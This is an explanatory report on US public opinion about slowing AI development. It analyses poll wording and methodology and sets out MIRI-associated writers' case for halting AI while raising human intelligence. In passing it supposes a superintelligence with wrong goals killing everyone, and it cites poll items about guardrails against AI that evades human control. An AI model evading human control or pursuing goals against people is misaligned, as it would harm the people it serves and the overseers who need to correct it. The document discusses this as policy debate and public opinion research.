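# Is public opinion shifting toward slower AI and human intelligence augmentation?

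## What would it mean for opinion to shift toward slower AI and human enhancement?

A shift in public opinion toward slower artificial intelligence (AI) and human enhancement would mean that more people now want AI development to slow down and would rather raise human intelligence than deploy AI quickly. Some people who worry about advanced AI hold both views because they think more intelligent humans would have a better chance of building it safely. Pollsters in the United States have asked about the pace of AI regularly since 2023. Intelligence augmentation, or raising what human minds can do, is an older idea, but pollsters ask about it less often.

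The claim has several parts, and each could be true without the others. People might want slower AI, want intelligence augmentation, or prefer augmentation to rapid AI deployment. Opinion has shifted only if at least one of these views has become more common, however many people already held it.

Separate polls on slower AI and human enhancement cannot show how many people support both. Suppose, with invented figures, that 65% of a country wants slower AI and 40% favours genetic enhancement. The share that holds both views could be anywhere from 5% (65 + 40 − 100) to 40%. A single survey that puts both questions to the same people can measure the overlap, but not which of the two technologies they prefer. Someone who dislikes both rapid AI and genetic enhancement may still think one is worse, and someone who welcomes both may want one sooner.

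### Slowdown, pause and ban

In a slowdown, AI development continues, but more slowly than companies would choose. A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable AI systems, either for a set time or until some condition holds. A ban legally prohibits a kind of AI system or use, with no end date unless the law states one.

Organisations that publish polls do not always distinguish banning one kind of AI from slowing AI down. Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that runs the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of US adults, found in 2023 that 63% supported banning AI that is smarter than humans, and it counted this as support for "slowdowns and regulation". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, supports a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In its press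 release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, it says that the signatories want secure innovation with controllable AI rather than slower development. On that view, a person can support the ban and want every other kind of AI developed at full speed. The institute also cites a poll in which 64% held that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. This position is closer to a pause on one kind of system than to a ban, because it would allow development once scientists agreed.

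Saying that AI moves "too fast" is a judgement about the world and doesn't commit the respondent to any policy. In the 2023 AIMS survey, more people supported policies to slow AI than said it was moving too fast. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 49% called the pace too fast, 30% were content with it and 19% were uncertain. According to a summary by OwnYourAI, a software vendor, 71% in the same survey supported government regulation to slow AI down and 69% supported a six-month pause.

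Part of that gap may come from how the researchers counted. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) explains that the AIMS team excludes "No opinion" answers when it calculates agreement. If the 71% and 69% were calculated this way, a fair comparison would also exclude the 19% who were uncertain about pace, which raises the share saying "too fast" to about 60%. The rest of the gap probably arises because endorsing a proposal is different from choosing a description, but the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

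Other questions about pace don't clearly measure whether people want slower AI. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 51% said yes, but people can be surprised by the pace and still welcome it. In the 2025 Axios Harris survey of 2,123 adults, 77% chose the answer that companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that result, but its headline does not match the question, because those respondents may have wanted slowness, quality, or both.

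### Two senses of intelligence augmentation

The older sense concerns tools. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) was an influential early statement of it. Licklider, an American psychologist, tracked his working hours in 1957 and found that he spent about 85% of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, which meant finding information, calculating, plotting graphs and teaching an assistant to plot them. Computers could do most of that better, so he proposed a partnership in which people set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines do the routine work in between.

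Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to last for a "fairly long interim", after which machines might outdo the human brain at most of what it does. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left 15 to use it, but he said the 15 might be 10 or 500.

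Two years later Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, turned the idea into a research programme at the Stanford Research Institute. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He argued that people already do this with artifacts (physical objects, including those for handling symbols), language, methodology and training, and he wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person using these aids. His main illustration was an architect who designs a building on a screen while a computer "clerk" redraws the view, looks up catalogue data and works out where the sun will glare. His team also tied a pencil to a brick and tried to write with it, to explore how people would think if writing had always been that hard.

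Engelbart himself distinguished between the two senses. He came to accept the term "intelligence amplifier", which he credited to W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics, but added that it "does not imply any attempt to increase native human intelligence". He thought native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited people's effectiveness, and that better tools and methods would help far more. Advocates of enhancement tend to think native intelligence is the main limit, at least on the hardest problems.

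Assistive AI, which is built to help people work and think while leaving decisions to them, is the present-day successor to Licklider's and Engelbart's ideas. People can be willing to use it without believing that it augments anyone. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a majority of Americans were open to letting AI assist them with day-to-day tasks, but far more expected AI to erode people's ability to think creatively than to improve it. Many of those respondents apparently see assistive AI as a convenience that reduces their mental ability somewhat, which is nearly the reverse of what Engelbart intended.

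Human enhancement means changing the body, brain or genes of people to raise their abilities beyond treating disease. For intelligence, the discussion centres on a few techniques:

- Polygenic embryo screening applies to in-vitro fertilisation (IVF). A laboratory scores each embryo by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants, and the parents choose which embryo to implant with the ranking in hand.
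- Gene editing changes the DNA itself, in an embryo or in a living person. Screening only chooses among embryos that the parents have already produced.
- Brain implants place electrodes in or on the brain to read its signals or stimulate it. An implant that lets a paralysed person move a cursor is a treatment; the same device becomes an enhancement when a healthy person uses it to gain an ability that people do not normally have.

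These techniques differ from assistive AI in who bears the risk and in how long they take. A child born from an embryo selected in 2026 would turn 25 in about 2052. Unlike users of assistive AI, people who hope such children will help with the problems of advanced AI therefore have a reason to want AI development to take decades.

A poll result about one sense is weak evidence about the other. Some questions also mix the two. In the 2023 AIMS survey, for example, 71% supported a global ban on "AI-enhanced humans". Respondents could have taken that phrase to mean people with brain implants, cyborgs from films or people using a very good chatbot, but it does not describe embryo screening.

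### How a poll supports a claim

A poll is useful when the people who answer resemble the people who do not. The surest way to achieve this is to use a probability panel, whose members the pollster recruits at random from the population. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports interviews with 2,140 adults from such a panel, some online and some by telephone, on 24–28 September 2026. AP-NORC is a polling partnership of the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago.

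An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, and the pollster weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. YouGov uses such a panel and invites readers of its articles to join it for pay. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May 2026 and weighted their answers by gender, age, race, education and 2024 presidential vote. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), used web panels to survey 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and weighted their answers by similar traits and by whether they had passed attention checks.

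Weighting corrects for the traits the pollster weights on, but it may not correct for other differences between samples, which can be large in surveys about AI. In late 2024, Pauketat and colleagues put the AIMS questions to 1,099 adults from commercial panels, who matched the census closely, and 1,510 adults from Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies. After weighting, the two samples' answers differed significantly on 82% of the items. Support for banning sentient AI was 66% in the panel sample and 57% in the Prolific sample. Only 16% of the Prolific sample reported no experience with robots or AI, compared with 48% of the panel sample, but neither this difference nor any demographic difference reliably explained the gaps in answers. A survey that switched between these sources from one year to the next could therefore show a nine-point change in support for a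 ban even if nobody had changed their mind.

A poll's margin of error measures only the error from random sampling, not errors from unrepresentative volunteers or slanted wording. For a share near 50% in a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, which would give a margin of about ±2.7 points. Weighting the responses raises the variance, by a factor of 1.67 according to the centre (the "design effect"), and this widens the margin to ±3.48. The difference between two independent polls is less certain than either poll alone. If each has a margin of 3.5 points, the margin on the change between them is 3.5 × √2, or about 5 points.

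The form of the question matters as much. Agree/disagree items ask respondents to judge one statement at a time, and some people tend to agree with any statement. In a poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026, 65% said that AI was advancing too quickly, and 65% also agreed that AI will make possible new methods that nobody can yet picture. Agreement was not automatic, since only 22% agreed that superintelligence would kill everyone. But respondents did not have to weigh the new possibilities against the speed. A forced choice can reveal a priority because it makes respondents pick between alternatives. However, people who reject both alternatives must still pick one or skip the question, so the pollster may report a preference that they do not hold.

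### What would count as a shift

Evidence of change comes from a trend question, which a pollster repeats in the same words to comparable samples at different dates. Small departures from this can create an apparent shift when opinion hasn't changed. On 9–11 May 2026, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" and 71% answered that it was moving too fast. Three weeks later, in the poll just described, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" and 65% said too quickly. Each poll had a margin of error of 3.5 points, so a six-point fall is larger than chance would usually produce. However, only the later question offered a "don't know" option, which 12% chose. Excluding those people raises the later figure to 74%, which turns the fall into a small rise. YouGov (2026), in its article on the later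 poll, called the earlier item only "a similar question" and did not report a decline.

Results from different pollsters are even harder to compare. The question behind Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) included a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and AP-NORC asked specifically about AI technology in the United States. A trend over time drawn from all these results would mostly reflect differences in wording.

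Interviewing the same people again measures change most precisely. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March for the first wave of its panel, and 1,241 of them answered again in the summer. The centre can therefore see who changed their views and in which direction, whereas two separate samples would show only the net change. A drawback is that people who have taken a long survey on AI may pay more attention to AI afterwards.

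Even a clear rise in "too fast" answers is ambiguous, because AI development itself has changed. Someone who wanted moderate progress in 2023 and still does may have gone from "about right" to "too fast" because AI companies sped up. More people would then want a slowdown, even though no one's preferred pace had changed. To tell whether preferences have changed, pollsters need to ask what pace or policy people want, as well as how fast they think AI is moving.

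To test the full claim, a pollster would have to ask people to weigh rapid AI deployment against intelligence augmentation in a single question, specify the kind of augmentation, and repeat the same wording over time with comparable samples, ideally from a probability panel. Separate trends in support for slower AI and for enhancement are weaker evidence. The claim would look doubtful if support for slower AI rose while support for enhancement stayed flat, but a rise in both would not confirm it, since the increases might come from different people.

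A two-way choice would force people who want slower AI but no embryo screening to pick the enhancement side just to register their objection to fast AI. Offering four combinations would avoid this: fast AI with or without human enhancement, and slower AI with or without it. If the claim is true in its enhancement sense, the share who choose slower AI with enhancement should grow. If only the share who choose slower AI without enhancement grew, that would mean people had become warier of AI but no more interested in enhancing themselves.

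## Why do some people want AI slowed so that human intelligence can be raised first?

Three writers who have argued in detail for combining slower AI with human enhancement have all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on the dangers of advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, belong to it. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years there on the same problem. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?* (2026), he concluded that he was not smart enough to solve it, and he doubts that anyone alive is. He now works on ways to produce people who might be smart enough.

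People who hold this view want a legal ban to stop the development of more capable AI, probably for decades, rather than just slow it. They hope that biotechnology can raise human intelligence in the meantime.

### From a hard problem to smarter people

The case starts with the alignment problem, which is how to build an AI with goals that people would want it to have. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans could solve it in principle, but that today's researchers are nowhere near doing so. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Book Review*, quotes their book, which calls the challenge "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill". Yudkowsky and Soares also think there will be only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from the mistake.

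Yudkowsky and Soares worry most about researchers' judgement of their own ideas. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, compares alignment researchers to alchemists, who could not tell a real method of making gold from one that only seemed convincing. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity with little evidence to guide him. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein would notice when they were rationalising, and would expect an idea to work only when it does.

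Many AI researchers would rather have AI solve alignment for them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to do so would already be dangerous, and that humans could not check its answer. They trust enhanced humans more because such people would have essentially the same brains and emotions as everyone else. This similarity does more to reduce the danger than to make the answer easier to check. Ordinary people would still have to decide whether the enhanced researchers were right about alignment, and could test the researchers' judgement only on easier problems.

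The case for enhancement depends heavily on the premise that present researchers couldn't solve alignment even with more time and money. Someone who thinks they could has a reason to want a pause, but no special reason to want smarter people.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs and the computer clusters that carry them out, with no exception for governments or militaries. In an interview that year, he said that a sane planet would shut AI down and work on human intelligence enhancement, though he called enhancement one of several long shots. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) proposes a treaty that would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. The treaty would also ban publishing research that makes AI more efficient,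 and its members would destroy a rogue data centre if they had to.

The book spends little time on what should happen during the halt. Alexander (2025), in *Book Review*, says the authors expect the halt to last decades and only "weakly suggest" enhancing people to work on AI safety. In the supplement, they call enhancement the most promising option they currently know of, although they are "very uncertain" that it would work and want other options explored too. They insist that it cannot run alongside AI development, because many enhanced researchers would need years or decades to solve alignment and would not win a race against AI companies.

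In his 2026 essay *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, Benson-Tilsen expects any halt to AI development to weaken with time. Inspectors can find a giant data centre by its demand for power, cooling and chips, but a researcher with an ordinary computer can keep working on the ideas behind more capable AI. A halt would therefore give humanity a limited number of years, which he thinks it would waste unless someone were already working on a lasting solution.

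His preferred solution is "reprogenetics", technology that lets parents make choices about the genes of their future children. He wants gains of roughly 30 to 50 IQ points, enough to raise someone from average to genius, or from genius to world class. Today's polygenic embryo screening is not enough to achieve that. Laboratories would have to make eggs or sperm from other cells, then select or edit over several rounds before producing an embryo. When a commenter pointed out that removing lead from poor countries' environments raises IQ far more cheaply, a supporter of reprogenetics welcomed the idea but replied that humanity particularly needs more extremely intelligent people, whom lead removal would not supply.

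Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as "tsvibt", gives another reason in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). ("HIA" means human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" means existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster.) People say they want advanced AI because it would cure diseases, extend life and make goods cheap. He argues that there would be less reason to gamble on AI if millions of brilliant people were already doing these things. This is probably the weakest step, since the cures would arrive only after the children had grown up. Until then, only the prospect of cures could reduce the demand for AI. In the later *FAQ* he presumes the effect is "not very large", because many AI developers want money, power or status and would find another justification for their work.

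### The two decades that children need

Children conceived with these methods would need 15 to 20 years to grow up, and AI companies may build artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than that. Benson-Tilsen accepts much of this objection, writing that reprogenetics will be "almost totally useless" if AGI arrives within 15 years. By AGI he means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation.

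He doubts, though, that anyone should be more than 80% confident of AGI within 15 years. He thinks current systems got most of their abilities by copying what humans had already worked out, and are still poor at producing good new concepts. New discoveries by AI could undermine this argument, which is the part of his case that AI progress tests most directly.

He also argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if AGI will probably come first. Suppose AGI, if it hasn't already arrived, has a 5% chance of arriving each year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is then 0.95^*t*, which is about 12.9% for 40 years and 7.7% for 50. If enhanced people could end the danger after 40 years instead of 50, humanity's chance of survival would rise by the difference, about 5 percentage points. With a 10% yearly chance, the gain would be about 1 point.

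In the same model, enhancement leaves much of the risk in place, because at 5% a year AGI arrives within 40 years in 87% of cases. If a halt removed the risk completely for the first 20 years and the 5% rate applied afterwards, the chance of getting through 40 years would rise from about 13% to 36%. Ending the danger at year 40 rather than year 50 would then add about 14 percentage points to the chance of getting through, compared with 5 without a halt. In this model the halt makes enhancement more valuable, which is the clearest quantitative reason to want both. But the model assumes that enhanced people would end the danger, which critics dispute.

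Enhancing adults would avoid waiting for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join such an effort if it had Manhattan Project-scale funding, but he expects it to take decades otherwise. Each experiment on an adult brain might take a year and yield one data point, whereas researchers can already compare genes and intelligence across large numbers of living people. Adult brains are also less flexible than children's, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make them hard to reach.

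Benson-Tilsen's schedule may be optimistic. He thinks genetic methods probably would not need testing from embryo to adult before use, because natural variation already shows what the genes do. One commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2*, his own list of the dangers, expected regulators to want at least one lightly modified generation to grow up healthy before anyone tried larger changes. The commenter's rough guess, made without much research, was about 50 years. Another commenter guessed that $200 million to $1 billion might make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in 5 to 10 years, after which the children would still have to grow up.

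Some critics would reverse the order. A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) suggested building a safe AI first, then using it to develop human enhancement more quickly and safely. That plan is attractive if today's researchers can solve alignment, so the disagreement is again about the first premise.

### Would enhanced people make AI safer?

A person with an IQ of 200 would still be far less capable than a superintelligence, and critics ask how such a person could control one. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the enhanced researchers would design a superintelligence that wanted what people want, so nobody would have to control it. The researchers would need enough intelligence to get the design right, which might be much less than the machine would have. This answers the objection about control, but nobody knows how much intelligence the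 design would take or whether any human brain could reach that level.

If engineers could build a brain interface that greatly improved thinking, AI developers might use the same hardware to build a superintelligence. Brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, might be even riskier because software can be copied within hours. Benson-Tilsen shares much of this concern. He thinks emulation would work but calls it very dangerous, and he expects it to take longer than reprogenetics. Genetic enhancement avoids the hardware problem, but it would still produce clever people who might choose to work on AI.

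*HIA and X-risk part 2* explores at length how raising human intelligence could bring dangerous AI sooner and leave laws further behind, although Benson-Tilsen does not believe every argument in it. More brainpower should speed up all research, but it may speed up AI development most. AI researchers can run many experiments in parallel, see quickly what works and combine their successes. Alignment researchers get less useful feedback from experiments, have to understand many constraints before they can contribute, and need patience and humility as well as a high IQ. Regulation might speed up least, since it depends on slow work such as explaining the danger and negotiating laws.

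He replies that people who are clever enough will see the danger. He argues that most leaders of AI research don't want everyone to die and would stop if they understood where the work was heading. He also thinks AI researchers would find it harder to dismiss warnings from large numbers of people who were plainly smarter and better informed than they were.

The available evidence gives this reply little support. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* points out that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them, including the mathematician Terence Tao, are trying to reduce the risk from AI. The commenter says they might never have thought about it ten years ago but no longer have that excuse, and concludes that intelligence does little for strategic judgement. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the essay that people still go into AI development despite many public warnings. But none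 of this shows how people well beyond today's range of ability would behave.

He also uses the "reversal test", which checks for bias towards the status quo. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI, and it would be a coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. *HIA and X-risk part 2* gives a good counterargument, which is that laws and customs have adapted to people as they are now. If so, a rapid change in either direction could weaken society's ability to regulate dangerous technology, and it would be no coincidence that the present level was safer.

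### Inequality, power and changed values

Enhancement could also cause harm unrelated to AI research. Critics responding to *New cause area* feared that enhanced groups would treat others as inferior, as happened in past atrocities, and that inventors would have little say over how governments used the technology. One asked effective altruists, the charity-minded community Benson-Tilsen was addressing, to condemn all forms of eugenics. Another worried about brilliant people with destructive aims and wanted moral enhancement to accompany any gain in intelligence. Benson-Tilsen also lists the risks that the first enhanced generation might form a close group that shared the same mistakes, and that people without enhancement might lose faith that they had a say in the future.

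He replies that parents should choose without pressure from the state, and that the technology should become cheap and widely available, starting in a liberal democracy. He expects enhanced children to vary too much to form a distinct class. He hopes society will meet these conditions, but a poor or authoritarian country might meet none of them.

Yudkowsky and Soares call fears of a power grab reasonable, but they think the problem is manageable if the people chosen for enhancement are visibly altruistic, gain intelligence slowly and work in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen instead assumes that everyone will have access, because he considers restricting enhancement to good people largely impractical and ethically fraught. Open access avoids concentrating power in a small group, but it also lets some enhanced people build AI, which restricting access helps prevent.

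### How many people hold this view, and do they claim public support?

Nobody seems to have counted the supporters. Benson-Tilsen believes that most people whose judgement he trusts on existential risk favour enhancing human intelligence, though some say so only in private. Few people appear to be working on it. In the *FAQ* he asks whether readers would rather be the 3,000th person working on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the 3rd on speeding up human intelligence amplification. He chose those numbers for effect, but they suggest that he considers the field very small.

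Even sympathetic readers of the book do not fully support its programme. Mowshowitz agrees that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, but he does not call for the halt now. He wants governments to develop the ability to agree on and enforce a treaty in case they need one. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe below 25%, and estimates that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99%. He prefers gradual measures, such as making AI companies more transparent.

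These writers claim that the public largely agrees with them about AI. Benson-Tilsen says most people don't want anyone to advance AGI. Yudkowsky said in his 2023 interview that he had assumed a halt had no popular support until friends told him people outside the technology industry were open to it.

In *New cause area*, Benson-Tilsen describes public opinion on reprogenetics as "quite split". He roughly guesses that 45% of people support using it to prevent disease and 55% oppose it, while 30% support using it to raise intelligence and 70% oppose it. His strategy depends on the second use, which most people oppose by his estimate. He thinks they are probably open to discussion, and that many parents will want the technology for their children's health. Since preventing disease and raising intelligence require almost the same tools, that demand could advance his plan even if most people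 never agree with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares are willing to work with anyone who wants to shut down frontier AI development, even people who disagree with them about enhancing human intelligence. They would wait until after a shutdown to argue over whether enhancement should be illegal or subsidised.

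## How many Americans want AI development slowed?

About six in ten Americans say AI is moving too fast, and fewer than one in ten say it is moving too slowly. The share saying "too fast" ranged from half to 71% across national polls in 2026. Support for halting work on more powerful AI varied much more, from 21% to 68% in polls taken between June and September, mainly because pollsters offered people different alternatives.

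Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a poll of registered voters, interviewed mostly by telephone. A Democratic and a Republican polling firm drew the voters at random from a national voter file. Gold's *The public wants a say in AI development* (2026) covers a poll for a new organisation that Alex Bores launched after losing a race for Congress in which the AI industry had made him a top target. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a September poll in which people wanted to slow AI down, but "very few" wanted to stop it completely.

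| Poll, 2026 | Respondents | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters, random sample from a voter file | The use of AI in the United States | 6 in 10 too quickly, 3 in 10 right pace, 6% too slowly |
| Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | US adults, probability panel | How AI is advancing | 63% too quickly, 19% about the right pace, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
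| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | US adults, opt-in panel | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | 71% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | US adults, opt-in panel | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 65% too quickly, 12% don't know |
| Gold, September | 1,502 registered voters | Whether AI is moving too fast | Half said too fast |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 US adults, opt-in panel | Whether to slow or stop AI | Slow it down; "very few" would stop it |
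| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 US adults, probability panel | The development of AI technology in the United States | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The Pew and AP-NORC figures are almost identical, but Pew let people say they were not sure. Excluding those people raises Pew's share to 75% (63 ÷ 84). The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* lists all three AP-NORC answers, which add up to 99%, so the same correction raises AP-NORC's figure only to 65%.

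Undecided people might explain the difference. If everyone who was unsure in Pew's poll had chosen "about the right pace", the result would have been 63% "too quickly" and 35% "about right", which is fairly close to AP-NORC's. But in the two Economist/YouGov polls, "too fast" was six points higher in the version without a "don't know" option, so some undecided people seem to lean towards "too fast" when they have to answer.

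Another possible explanation is that AP-NORC and Fox News asked about AI in the United States, while Pew and The Economist asked about AI in general. Among people who gave an opinion, 65% or slightly fewer answered "too fast" when asked about the United States, compared with 71% to 75% when asked about AI in general. Naming the country may remind some people of competition with China. A pollster could test whether the wording matters by giving each version to a random half of one sample.

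Even a well-worded question about the pace of AI doesn't show which kind of AI people have in mind. In the same February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) asked for the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer (29%), followed by robots and science fiction (8%), images and videos (7%), and generative AI and language models (6%). Many people who say AI is advancing too quickly may therefore be thinking of products they already encounter, and may have no view on how fast companies should build more capable systems. Fox News asked about the *use* of AI, which makes this interpretation even more likely.

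Some people who say AI is moving "too fast" are not pessimistic about it. In the early May poll by The Economist and YouGov, 51% were pessimistic about AI's effects on society and 25% were optimistic, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Since 71% said "too fast", at least 20% of respondents must have said so without being pessimistic.

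### A halt beats no regulation but loses to safety standards

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much the alternative on offer can change an answer. In June the institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for the most advanced AI:

- No regulation would put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.
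- Mandatory standards would make companies add safety and security measures to their most advanced models, including guardrails against the creation of bioweapons and against AI that evades human control.
- A ban would bar systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Because it would end when that condition was met, it is really a pause.

Voters preferred the pause to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the pause by 66% to 21%. They also preferred standards to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. The institute concludes that people who support the pause are more opposed to unregulated AI than in favor of prohibition.

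The numbers support that conclusion. Anyone whose first choice was a pause should have picked it over both alternatives, so at most about 21% of voters put it first, leaving aside those who were unsure. At least 42% (63 − 21) preferred a pause to no regulation but not to standards. Mandatory standards have much firmer support, because at least 44% (78 + 66 − 100) would choose them over either alternative.

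Safety standards can slow AI development, since a company that has to test a model and add guardrails will usually take longer to release it. Some of the 66% may have chosen standards for that reason, while others may have expected companies to meet them without losing time. The forced choices do not separate these groups, so the 66% is not evidence of opposition to slower AI.

Voters responded very differently to nearly the same idea elsewhere in the survey. When asked whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. So at least 48% of voters both agreed with this condition and preferred standards to a pause.

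Those two answers are compatible. AI "smarter than humans" may sound much further away than AI "more powerful than today's", so a person could want only rules for now and a halt later. The standards option also included guardrails against AI evading human control, so it may have seemed to address the same danger. But the agree/disagree question mentioned no downsides or alternative policies, which probably accounts for part of the 82%.

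The institute found a similar effect with data centres. Support for an identically worded ban on a local data centre was 57% when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38% when the alternative was one with guardrails.

Wording affected support for federal oversight of AI less than support for a pause, which had a majority only under some wordings. Majorities favored oversight in all eight questions. The smallest majority (59%) supported national-security tests for the most capable models, and the largest (78%) chose mandatory standards over no regulation. A formal review, like the one for new drugs, was chosen over a lighter approach by 68%. Respondents preferred required review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led standards by 62% to 24%.

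### How many people want a pause?

In other polls, about half to two-thirds of respondents have favoured a pause. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports a September 2026 Politico poll in which 48% of Americans favoured pausing the development of more advanced AI models and 31% favoured continuing it. The other 21% took neither side.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found more support in the same month when it asked over 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator set safety rules, and it would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it.

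The question about the bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, and voters could only accept or reject the two together. Someone who wanted only one might still have said yes. Others might have said yes mainly because they wanted the new regulator and saw the pause as a way to make Congress create it.

Among people who took a side, support for a halt was 24% when the alternative was mandatory standards, 61% when it was continued development, 73% in the question about the bill, and 79% when the alternative was no regulation. The last three questions did not offer strict rules without a halt, which most people seem to prefer when given that option.

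The Future of Life Institute (2025) also found broad support for a pause. In its October survey, nearly three-quarters of US adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. These shares total well over 100%, so more than a third of adults must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause followed by slow development, or approved of any proposal that sounded cautious.

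Respondents in that survey put AI companies fourth among those who should decide about both expert-level and superhuman AI, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations. Some of the support for slower AI may therefore come from people who want to take the decision away from companies, whatever pace the new decision-makers would choose.

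Majority support for a pause can be consistent with the CBS News finding that very few people want to stop AI. "Stop" suggests a permanent end to all AI, whereas a pause would let people keep the chatbots they already use.

### China, mistakes and breakthroughs

Some pollsters include an argument for speed in their questions. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of registered voters, eight in ten preferred a careful approach that would manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

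The Axios Harris poll earlier that year offered a different reason for speed, which was earlier breakthroughs. Most respondents (77%) wanted companies to go slowly and get AI right, even if that might delay breakthroughs, while the other 23% wanted breakthroughs sooner, even if that meant mistakes (Axios, *Americans to business*, 2025).

Both majorities are larger than the share saying "too fast" in any of the 2026 polls, even though people had heard a reason to favour speed. The lack of a middle option probably explains much of the gap. In Fox News's December poll, voters who were content with the pace had to choose between "careful" and "rapid". About a month later, Fox News found that six in ten voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and three in ten thought the pace was right. Even if everyone who found AI too quick chose "careful" in December, another 20 points must have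 come from other voters. Many of them may think AI companies are already being careful.

The wording also encourages cautious answers. Few people will say they are against managing risks or getting things right, and neither necessarily means developing AI more slowly than companies do now. The Axios Harris question at least used the word "slowly". The Fox News question is better evidence that voters reject the China argument for taking risks than that they want a particular pace.

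Many Americans want the country to be cautious about AI and also to stay ahead. In the September CBS News poll, most respondents thought the United States needed AI to be competitive and had to develop it faster than China, yet they wanted development to slow down. These views would be consistent if respondents thought the United States had a large enough lead to slow down, or if they expected China to slow down too. Some may not have noticed the tension. A question that forces a choice between caution and competition doesn't show how much such people care about the option they don't pick.

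AP-NORC avoided this problem by asking about each priority separately. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times. About half said the same about promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

The China argument had also failed in an earlier poll. In September 2023, the AI Policy Institute and YouGov presented 1,118 Americans with the argument that it would be better for the United States than for China to have superintelligence. They did so in five different questions, and a majority rejected the argument each time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* In the same poll, 63% of voters said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The consistent answers make it less likely that one slanted question produced the result,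 though the same group wrote all five.

### Who pays for the poll and who answers it

Several of these polls come from groups that want AI regulated or paused. Such a group can get a helpful result without falsifying anything, by choosing the topic, describing its preferred policy in attractive detail and publicising the most favourable number.

Sponsorship has not obviously raised the share of people who say AI is moving too fast. Bores's organisation is worried about AI and would have welcomed a high figure, but the poll conducted for it found the lowest share in the table, at half of voters. The same voters ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about.

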